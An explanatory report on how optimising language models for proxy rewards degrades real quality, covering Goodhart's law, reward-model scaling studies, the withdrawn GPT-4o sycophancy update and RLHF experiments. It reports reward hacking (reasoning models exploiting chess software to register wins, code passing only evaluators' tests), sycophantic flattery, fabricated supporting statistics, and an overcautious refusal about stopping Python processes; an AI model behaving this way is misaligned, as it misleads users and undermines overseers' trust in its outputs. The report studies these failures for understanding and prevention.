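# How optimising language models for user approval or benchmark scores can make them worse at other things

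## What does it mean to over-optimise a language model?

A language model is a program that continues text, for example by answering a question. It produces one fragment at a time, drawing each from candidates to which it has assigned probabilities. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these programs into assistants by training them to score well on something countable, such as how often users press the thumbs-up button, how often code passes its tests, or how highly another model rates the answer. Each of these is a proxy measure, which developers optimise in place of the real goal, such as answers that help people or software that works. Over-optimising a model means continuing to train it after higher proxy scores have stopped bringing better results on the real goal.

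People also use the phrase more loosely, for any case where a model gets better at what its makers trained it to do and worse, or seemingly worse, at something else. This covers several kinds of damage with different causes. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how training works and where the scores come from.

### From raw text to reward

Training begins with pre-training. The developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the fragment of text that comes next. This stage uses most of the computing power, according to a textbook chapter published by Manning. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a court judgment in the right style, but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

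Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the same prediction task but with a far smaller set of example answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prepared their models this way, with two passes over human-written demonstrations. Nothing at this stage scores an answer as a whole, and the model learns to imitate the examples whatever their quality.

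In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the model's probabilities so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. For this report, where the reward comes from matters more than the details of the algorithm.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the score being optimised is based on people comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the one they prefer. Asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly, and those choices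 are themselves an imperfect guide to what is good for people. As an example of the second problem, Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to *appear* to grasp a ball. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the whole method assumes that judgements from hired labellers in a controlled setting mirror what later users want.

A company with many users can also get its training signal from them. Users give explicit ratings, as well as what Lambert calls implicit feedback, such as asking for a new answer, closing the tab, or typing something angry. These signals are plentiful and come from real use, but they mostly record users' immediate reactions to an answer. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model had looked good on the company's own metrics, but the updated model validated nearly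 anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update after three days.

The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether the code compiles, the tests pass, or the final figure matches the answer key. Developers call this a verifiable reward. It involves no human taste and no learned judge that could be misled, but it is still a proxy, because a test suite runs a program on only some inputs, and a program that passes every test can still be wrong on the rest. *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds one more source of reward, the approval of another language model working from written criteria, which amounts to a reward model with instructions.

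A current assistant has typically been through several of these stages. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes the result as a blend of partly conflicting objectives, with a rule at each stage that keeps the model from moving too far from where the previous stage left it.

The usual rule of that kind is the KL penalty. KL divergence (the letters stand for Kullback and Leibler, two statisticians) says how far a trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Developers subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so that for a prompt *x* and an answer *y* the training algorithm works with

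score = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where r is the reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β is a number that the developer picks. If the two models find the answer equally likely, the logarithm is zero and the penalty vanishes. Averaged over the answers that the model in training writes, the logarithm *is* the KL divergence, and β is its price. Say the starting model gives two possible answers an even chance, and training moves the odds to 90 and 10. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. At β = 0.1 the move costs 0.037 of reward, and training favours it only if the average reward rises by more than that.

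The KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, whether or not the movement does harm. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model raise the KL divergence without affecting its scores, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially and barely raise the divergence. So a low KL divergence doesn't show that the model's other abilities are intact.

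### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, and it comes from monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart worked for seventeen years as a monetary adviser at the Bank of England, according to the note on him in *Competition and Credit Control* (2014). In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly tried to restrain inflation by targeting a monetary aggregate, which is a particular measure of the money in an economy. Each bank picked an aggregate that had so far kept a stable relationship with national income and hence with prices. By 1975, Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen to target. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, he remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse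 once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

Goodhart meant his remark as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Others took it seriously, and the best-known version is a later paraphrase that he credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart explained the collapse mainly by incentives. People adjust their behaviour to a target, and the authorities like to show that they have met it. But some of the collapse could equally have happened because earlier good luck didn't last, since the banks had picked each aggregate for its unusually good record.

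*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from that ambiguity. It defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because any inexact measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for error in its favour. Suppose a developer has a model write a hundred answers to one question and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. That answer is probably good, but the reward model probably also overrates it. Gao and colleagues show that when quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the real share of the apparent gain is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores two points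 above average is, on expectation, one point better than average. No choice of measure avoids this effect entirely, but it is mild, because expected quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. If quality falls as the score rises, there must be another cause, or the errors don't have the shape that the formula assumes.

One candidate explanation is extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy did track the goal in the range where people observed it, but optimisation pushes the model out of that range. Suppose all the answers in the comparisons behind a reward model were fairly short, so the longer one was always better. The reward model then scores length, and the language model's answers grow well beyond anything the labellers saw, to a point where more length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues report that their other experiments had a real problem with very long answers where a short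 one would be preferable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the behaviour can change sharply.

Length can also illustrate causal Goodhart, but the explanation is different. Perhaps long answers were better because informative answers tend to be long. Informativeness then causes both the length and the quality, and length itself contributes nothing. A model that learns to pad its answers raises the measure without making the answers better, even at ordinary lengths. With a real model it may be hard to tell which of the two explanations is true, and Manheim and Garrabrant warn that the variants often occur together.

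Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party whose aims differ from those of whoever set the measure. The usual example is the (possibly legendary) bounty that British officials in India offered for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for this kind of behaviour. Maier and colleagues cite experiments with two later reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were told to win against a chess engine. When legal play looked hopeless, the models often exploited flaws in the software around the game to register a win. *Four LLM loss functions* attributes the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to the same kind of pressure from automatic checks. It is debatable whether a language model has "aims" in the sense that the cobra breeders did, but either way, the models' own actions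 in the chess experiments made the recorded result differ from the real one.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new examples of the same kind. An over-optimised model may get high scores from the reward model even on new prompts and still be less useful. The distinction is not sharp, though. Gao and colleagues suggest that one can regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

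### Three kinds of damage

Suppose a developer trains version 2 of a model to pass more automatic coding tests than version 1 did. The scores below, out of 100, are invented.

| Share of work that succeeds | Its role | Version 1 | Version 2 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes the automatic tests | Proxy measure | 60 | 75 | The intended gain |
| Code that does what the client asked, on an engineer's inspection | Real goal | 55 | 48 | Overoptimisation |
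| Short stories that editors call good | Untargeted ability | 70 | 62 | Collateral loss |
| Contract summaries without errors | Untargeted ability | 64 | 64 | Neglect |

The engineers' row shows overoptimisation. The tests stood in for working software, and the test score rose by fifteen points while the amount of working software fell. If the engineers' figure had stayed at 55, the extra training would only have been useless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls that the weak form of the law and the harmful case the strong form. The stories show collateral loss, an absolute fall in an ability that the training did not target. The contract summaries show neglect, since effort and data went elsewhere and the score did not change. Whether the summaries suffered at all depends on what version 2 would have scored if the developer had put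 some of that effort into contracts, and no such table can contain that number.

Only the engineers' row is an example of Goodhart's law in the strict sense, which is that optimising hard for a measure weakens its link to the goal it stands for. Nobody used the coding tests to measure fiction, so the law can't explain why the stories get worse. The explanation must lie in how training for one task affects a model's performance on another.

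It seems more useful to define a measure's goal as the specific thing it tracks, and to keep a separate name for losses outside that goal. Better coding tests could fix the problem in the engineers' row but not the one in the editors' row, and a broader definition of the goal hides this difference. The broader definition is still coherent. The developer presumably wanted a good assistant, stories included, and chose to train on coding tests because they were available. On that view, the tests were a poor proxy for general usefulness, and the decline in fiction is an example of Goodhart's law. Maier and colleagues reason along these lines when they argue that optimisation sacrifices whatever features of the goal the proxy leaves out, and Lambert counts "lower quality in any domain" among the downsides of over-optimisation.

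Deciding whether a real complaint is about overoptimisation requires knowing what the developer intended. In 2023 many users said that chatbots had had "too much RLHF" because they refused innocent requests. When asked how to kill all the Python processes on a server ("kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a program), Anthropic's Claude 2.1 replied that it should not give recommendations about harming processes. That looks like overoptimisation if the company wanted a model that refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, but trained it on a measure that rewarded refusal too freely. Lambert is wary of blaming the training method. Developers choose a balance between safety and other abilities when they write guidelines for the training data, and system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) also affect refusals. If a developer knowingly accepted some silly refusals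 for the sake of caution, the training measure matched the developer's goal, and users were objecting to the goal itself.

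## Why can pushing a measure further make the real goal worse?

An imprecise measure is not enough to produce this harm. In regressional Goodhart, where a score is quality plus an independent error and both follow a bell curve, a fixed share of any high score is real. With both curves centred on zero, the average quality of the answers that score t is

t · σV² / (σV² + σE²)

where σV² is the variance of quality and σE² the variance of the error. Even if the error has three times the variance of quality, a quarter of every extra point is real, so a developer still gains by selecting harder.

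Selecting from more answers brings smaller and smaller gains. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is expected to lie 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.5 above, the best of 1,000 lies 3.2 above, and the best of 10,000 lies 3.9 above. So if the measure's errors are pure noise, quality keeps rising with more selection, but more and more slowly. For quality to start falling, the errors must follow a different distribution or be related to how good the answer is.

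### Rare, enormous errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are the usual example. A reward model's errors would be heavy-tailed if, on rare occasions, it gave an absurdly high score to an unremarkable answer.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such errors, raising the minimum score for selection eventually makes the average quality of the selected answers fall back to that of an answer picked at random. The proof assumes that error and quality are independent, that quality has a finite average, and that extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error. Under these assumptions, almost all very high scores come from huge errors rather than superb answers. For example, suppose quality rarely exceeds 3 and one answer in 10,000 gets a hundred points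 by mistake. A minimum score of 2 selects mostly good answers, but raising it to 50 leaves only the wrongly scored ones, which are of ordinary quality.

Quality therefore rises and then falls back to its starting level. It can't fall below that level as long as error and quality are independent, because a better answer is always at least as likely to pass the cutoff as a worse one.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting point. Suppose the starting model's answers have an error above t with probability 1/t³, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A new model that gives such answers once in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score at least one point higher. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.013 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If scores instead followed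 a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, a one-point rise would require a divergence of at least 0.5 nats. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed scores, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, though they don't claim that training would find such a model. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound as the developer relaxes the penalty.

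### Errors that depend on quality

If a score's errors are not independent of quality, selecting for higher scores can lower quality even when the errors have thin tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. For answers within one standard deviation of the average, the score includes a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of two. For all other answers, the score is exact. The score is right on average at every level of quality, yet average quality works out to about 0.74 for answers that score above 1 and about 0.34 for answers that score above 3. Outstanding answers are much rarer than mediocre ones with a large lucky error, so raising the threshold leaves mostly mediocre answers.

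The dependence in that example is an assumption. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how it can arise from scarcity. In the paper's model, a designer wants more of several attributes of the world but can write only some of them into a machine's objective. The world can hold only a limited amount of these attributes together, so more of one eventually means less of another.

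They illustrate this with a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the model caps the sum of the four squares at 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers have the system maximise only revenue and engagement quality. The starting values below are invented.

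| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy: revenue + engagement | Utility: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises by four points and then falls by nearly six, ending below its starting value. At the start, giving up a little diversity frees enough attention to gain a lot of revenue, but by the end, even a small gain in revenue requires giving up much more diversity. The proxy's error is the negative of what it leaves out, so the error grows exactly as diversity and well-being shrink.

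The general theorem covers any objective that omits at least one attribute, and it has two main conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or is harder to achieve. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Fully optimising the proxy then pushes utility below any given level. In the table, the damage stops at 14.1 only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero.

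The argument depends on the attributes competing for resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine could hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain on a suitably chosen proxy would be a real gain. They also show that an incomplete proxy helps over small steps if it includes the attributes that matter most at the time and the machine wastes no resources. A language model's answers also have limited resources, such as length and the reader's patience, so a paragraph of reassurance may take the place of a needed warning. Other qualities, such as good spelling and good arithmetic, hardly compete. The theorem also applies to a machine that optimises all the way, whereas a developer can stop training at any time. It therefore gives a reason to expect a turning point but doesn't show whether a given training run will reach it.

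*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues at Fudan University (2026), extends this idea to human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checks. Its "proxy compression hypothesis" starts from the fact that any reward reduces many features of an answer to one number, so very different answers can receive the same score. For example, a program that checks only the final line may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, training gradually shifts the model towards fabrication. Wang and colleagues add that retraining the judge alongside the model may leave both with the same blind spots. The hypothesis helps sort known cases, but developers can't use it to work out how much training is too much.

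### Measuring the turning point

In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, set out to measure when further optimisation starts to make the real goal worse. Using human judges would have required an enormous number of paid judgements, because the differences in quality are small and must be measured at many points during optimisation. So they replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and defined its scores as the truth.

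The gold model compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and always marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 100,000 such comparisons, holding back a tenth for checking, to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies learned only from the gold model's choices, much as an ordinary reward model learns from people's. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the real quality of its answers.

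The experiments optimised with reinforcement learning, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. This leaves the model unchanged but shifts the distribution of answers, and the KL divergence from the original distribution has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n.

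Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. (This β is different from the β in the previous section, which was the weight on KL divergence.) The researchers found the formulas by trying different shapes, and they warn that the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

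Take α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values. The best-of-n curve then works out as follows.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence, in nats | d | Real gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The gain peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5, and falls back to zero at d = 5. Most of the gain comes from the first hundred samples. Losing it all would take about 200 billion samples, far more than anyone would generate for one question and far outside the experiment's range. With these values, overshooting with best-of-n sampling mainly wastes computing power.

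Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced and the distance keeps growing. Its curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at a value of d about 2.7 times as large, whatever the coefficients. In the experiment, reinforcement learning took much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve the answers and to make them worse. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL divergence of 10 nats therefore has different effects under the two methods, so a developer can't assume that a safe limit for one is safe for the other.

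Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. With the size of the language model and the number of comparisons fixed, β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in step with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit all sizes, so a bigger reward model mostly delayed and softened the fall. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, whereas going over the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

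The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. They compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher level and gained less, but it did not seem to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner, as a more capable model might. Both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold score. This may not hold for other sizes, since they compared only two.

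Noise that follows a bell curve can't explain the fall in gold score, but heavy-tailed noise could. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. The scores for 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 outputs of a chat model mostly looked close to a bell curve, though one result for random text was ambiguous. The researchers also used an algorithm to search for text with extremely high scores. Its best find was so improbable that producing it even 1 per cent of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. If errors have such light tails and are independent of quality, overoptimisation shouldn't happen at all.

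Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors are probably not independent, meaning that features that inflate a reward model's score also tend to make an answer worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimised answers move outside the range of the reward model's training data. The two explanations are compatible, but neither team tested them directly. Heavy tails also remain possible, because the tail measurements came from different reward models than OpenAI's and such a search covers only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

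### The same pattern without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a reward model, so it should avoid the problem if the only cause is repeatedly querying a flawed one. It trains the language model on a fixed set of comparisons, making each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. A setting controls how far the model can drift from that starting point.

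Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with seven settings of the drift control. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat ones written by people. As the permitted drift grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. With a loose setting, many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

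Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

Length didn't fully account for the decline either. DPO is known to produce ever longer answers, and Rafailov and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a correction for length. Win rates still rose and then fell, and the correction may even have made the decline worse.

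Their explanation is that many different models can fit the same comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and one labeller preferred A to B while another preferred B to A. A model meets DPO's training objective whenever it makes A and B equally likely. It can do this by giving each of them half the time, or by almost never giving either and nearly always answering C, which no labeller saw. Real data sets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so many models can fit the comparisons and still behave badly elsewhere. The researchers also trained small networks on an artificial task with a single comparison, and all three methods shifted probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

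### How much improvement can the data support?

Gao's team varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model, in which the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing anything about their quality. A language model then uses the results to pick better answers, with a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point. Its expected gain can't exceed

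σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit.

Intuitively, the term with M arises because the comparisons give the model information only about the answers that appear in them, of which there are at most 2M. The model can do no better than find the best of those answers. The best of many draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws, as at the start of this section. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent when p is 1.

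The experiments matched this slow growth. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. The square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in that peak. When they added noise that flipped about a third of the gold model's labels, the fit was slightly looser, and log M without the square root did about as well. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed language model and did not train any model by reinforcement learning.

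The practical advice is to let K grow in step with log M and no further. But in the theoretical construction, going further does no harm, because the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons. Optimising such an estimate harder never lowers expected quality, which just levels off. Quality falls only if the reward model wrongly gives confident high scores to kinds of answer for which there is hardly any evidence. A trained neural network may well do this, and nothing in ordinary reward-model training prevents it.

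*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) derives the exact gain in reward from the best possible training under a KL penalty. The gain equals the penalty's weight times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the starting model to the trained one and one in the opposite direction. The paper presents this as a refutation of the earlier rule that the gain grows with √KL. For rewards that follow a bell curve, however, the formula reduces to that rule, so the disagreement concerns rewards with other distributions. In the paper's tests, best-of-n sampling came close to the theoretical limit and two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short, which agrees with Gao's finding that reinforcement learning gains less reward per unit of KL divergence. The paper also shows mathematically that training on a flawed reward instead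 of the true one loses more as the errors grow and as the penalty weakens.

### A model in place of people

Gao's experiment used the output of another neural network, the gold model, as its "truth". A fall in the gold score therefore doesn't prove that people would have liked the optimised answers less.

Some features of the set-up probably make the problem look smaller than it is. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not the gap between labellers' choices and what people want. Their gold model and proxies also came from the same model family, so they may have shared errors that the comparison couldn't reveal. Aouad and colleagues used different families for their gold model and proxies, which makes shared errors less of a concern, but they fitted the height of the peak, not the descent after it.

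The gold model could also be biased in the other direction, scoring answers too low. It was trained on a limited set of answers, so once optimisation has produced very unusual text, its scores are also unreliable, and it may give low scores to answers that people would have found perfectly good. The experiment cannot distinguish this kind of error from a real decline. GPT-4's judgements of the Reddit summaries come from a different and stronger model, which makes it less likely that the hump is a quirk of one gold model, but they are still not human judgements.

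According to Rafailov and colleagues, user studies in *AlpacaFarm*, a project by Dubois and colleagues, also found overoptimisation. But Aouad and colleagues say they have yet to test their own law on human preferences. The case for a turning point in real systems is therefore stronger than the case for any particular formula. Two sets of researchers found a turning point using different judges, tasks and training methods, and the theory gives reasons to expect one whenever errors and quality are linked. The values of α and β are specific to the models that produced them, so a developer who wants to know where the peak lies for a new system has to measure it, using judges more reliable than the proxy.

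## What happens when models are trained on users' immediate approval?

The overoptimisation experiments described so far mostly used another model's scores in place of people's opinions. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 involved real users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI had changed the model's training partly so that it would take more account of what users liked.

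### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

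OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. It also included fresher training data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

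A calculation with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6, so training favours frankness. If its weight drops to 60 per cent, the scores are 6.8 and 7.2, and training favours flattery. The two answers score equally when the primary signal has two-thirds of the weight. Since reinforcement learning keeps reinforcing whichever answer scores higher, a modest change in the weights can reverse the direction of training and produce a large change in behaviour.

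OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company tracks their thumbs ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they use the product. But such tests are weak evidence about a model trained on thumbs ratings, because a rise in thumbs-up clicks shows only that the training met its target, not whether the target was a good one.

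Experienced staff at OpenAI try out each new model before launch, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy either, although the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, discourages it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

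The company then promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence of them is a rough measurement or a tester's judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It did not promise in either of its two public accounts to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

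Outsiders can't check most of this explanation. In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't say what the primary reward signal measures, how much weight each signal had, how it turned clicks into a reward, or how large the differences in the A/B tests were. It also doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would be the most direct way to find out how much of the flattery that signal caused. The company calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part".

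The two accounts also differ slightly on how thumbs ratings were used. The earlier and shorter one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents them as something the company already used to teach its models, and says the mistake was to focus too much on short-term feedback. The later account describes the thumbs reward as new in the update. Both could be true if the ratings had previously played some other part in training. But it matters whether the fault lay in using the ratings at all, giving them too much weight, or collecting them too soon after the answer.

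### Why would people approve of answers that harm them?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggest several reasons why users might approve of harmful behaviour. Users like to see their opinions and plans confirmed. They also rate answers straight away, whereas bad advice may take weeks to cause harm. Often they can't see what the model did. If an assistant says it has booked a flight, the user can't immediately tell that the booking system returned an error. A few users may also reward harmful behaviour on purpose because they want more of it.

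These causes need different remedies. Asking for the rating a month later would expose the missing flight, but it might not help with someone who still enjoys having been agreed with. Paying expert judges might remove the malicious ratings and some of the vanity, but experts also miss errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people overlooked subtle mistakes and approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. It also tests what happens when a model is trained on judgements with such weaknesses.

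### More approval without more right answers

Wen and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers could reliably check the answers in both tasks, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

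The researchers trained the question-answering model with RLHF in two separate runs. In one run the reward model predicted the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments with no time limit. In the other it predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed in a pilot that people checked a program mainly by running two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two human evaluators.

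Real people then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced which answer. Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

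| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judges without a time limit | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

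Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than if they had tossed a coin. They didn't seem to be trying less hard. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

After training, wrong answers were harder to catch. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, or made up irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it backed a wrong answer with fabricated statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programming model's code became more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on their own tests. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent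 of the full set. The model's attempt at the same problem before training passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but typically failed an evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also used the same algorithm to train models on correctness itself. These models gave more right answers, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The original result is therefore unlikely to have come from a faulty training set-up, and more likely came from the difference between what was rewarded and what was true.

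The word "mislead" in the paper's title refers to the effect on people. The experiment doesn't establish that the models had anything like an intention to deceive. The researchers also tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its code. It did little better than chance on the models in this experiment.

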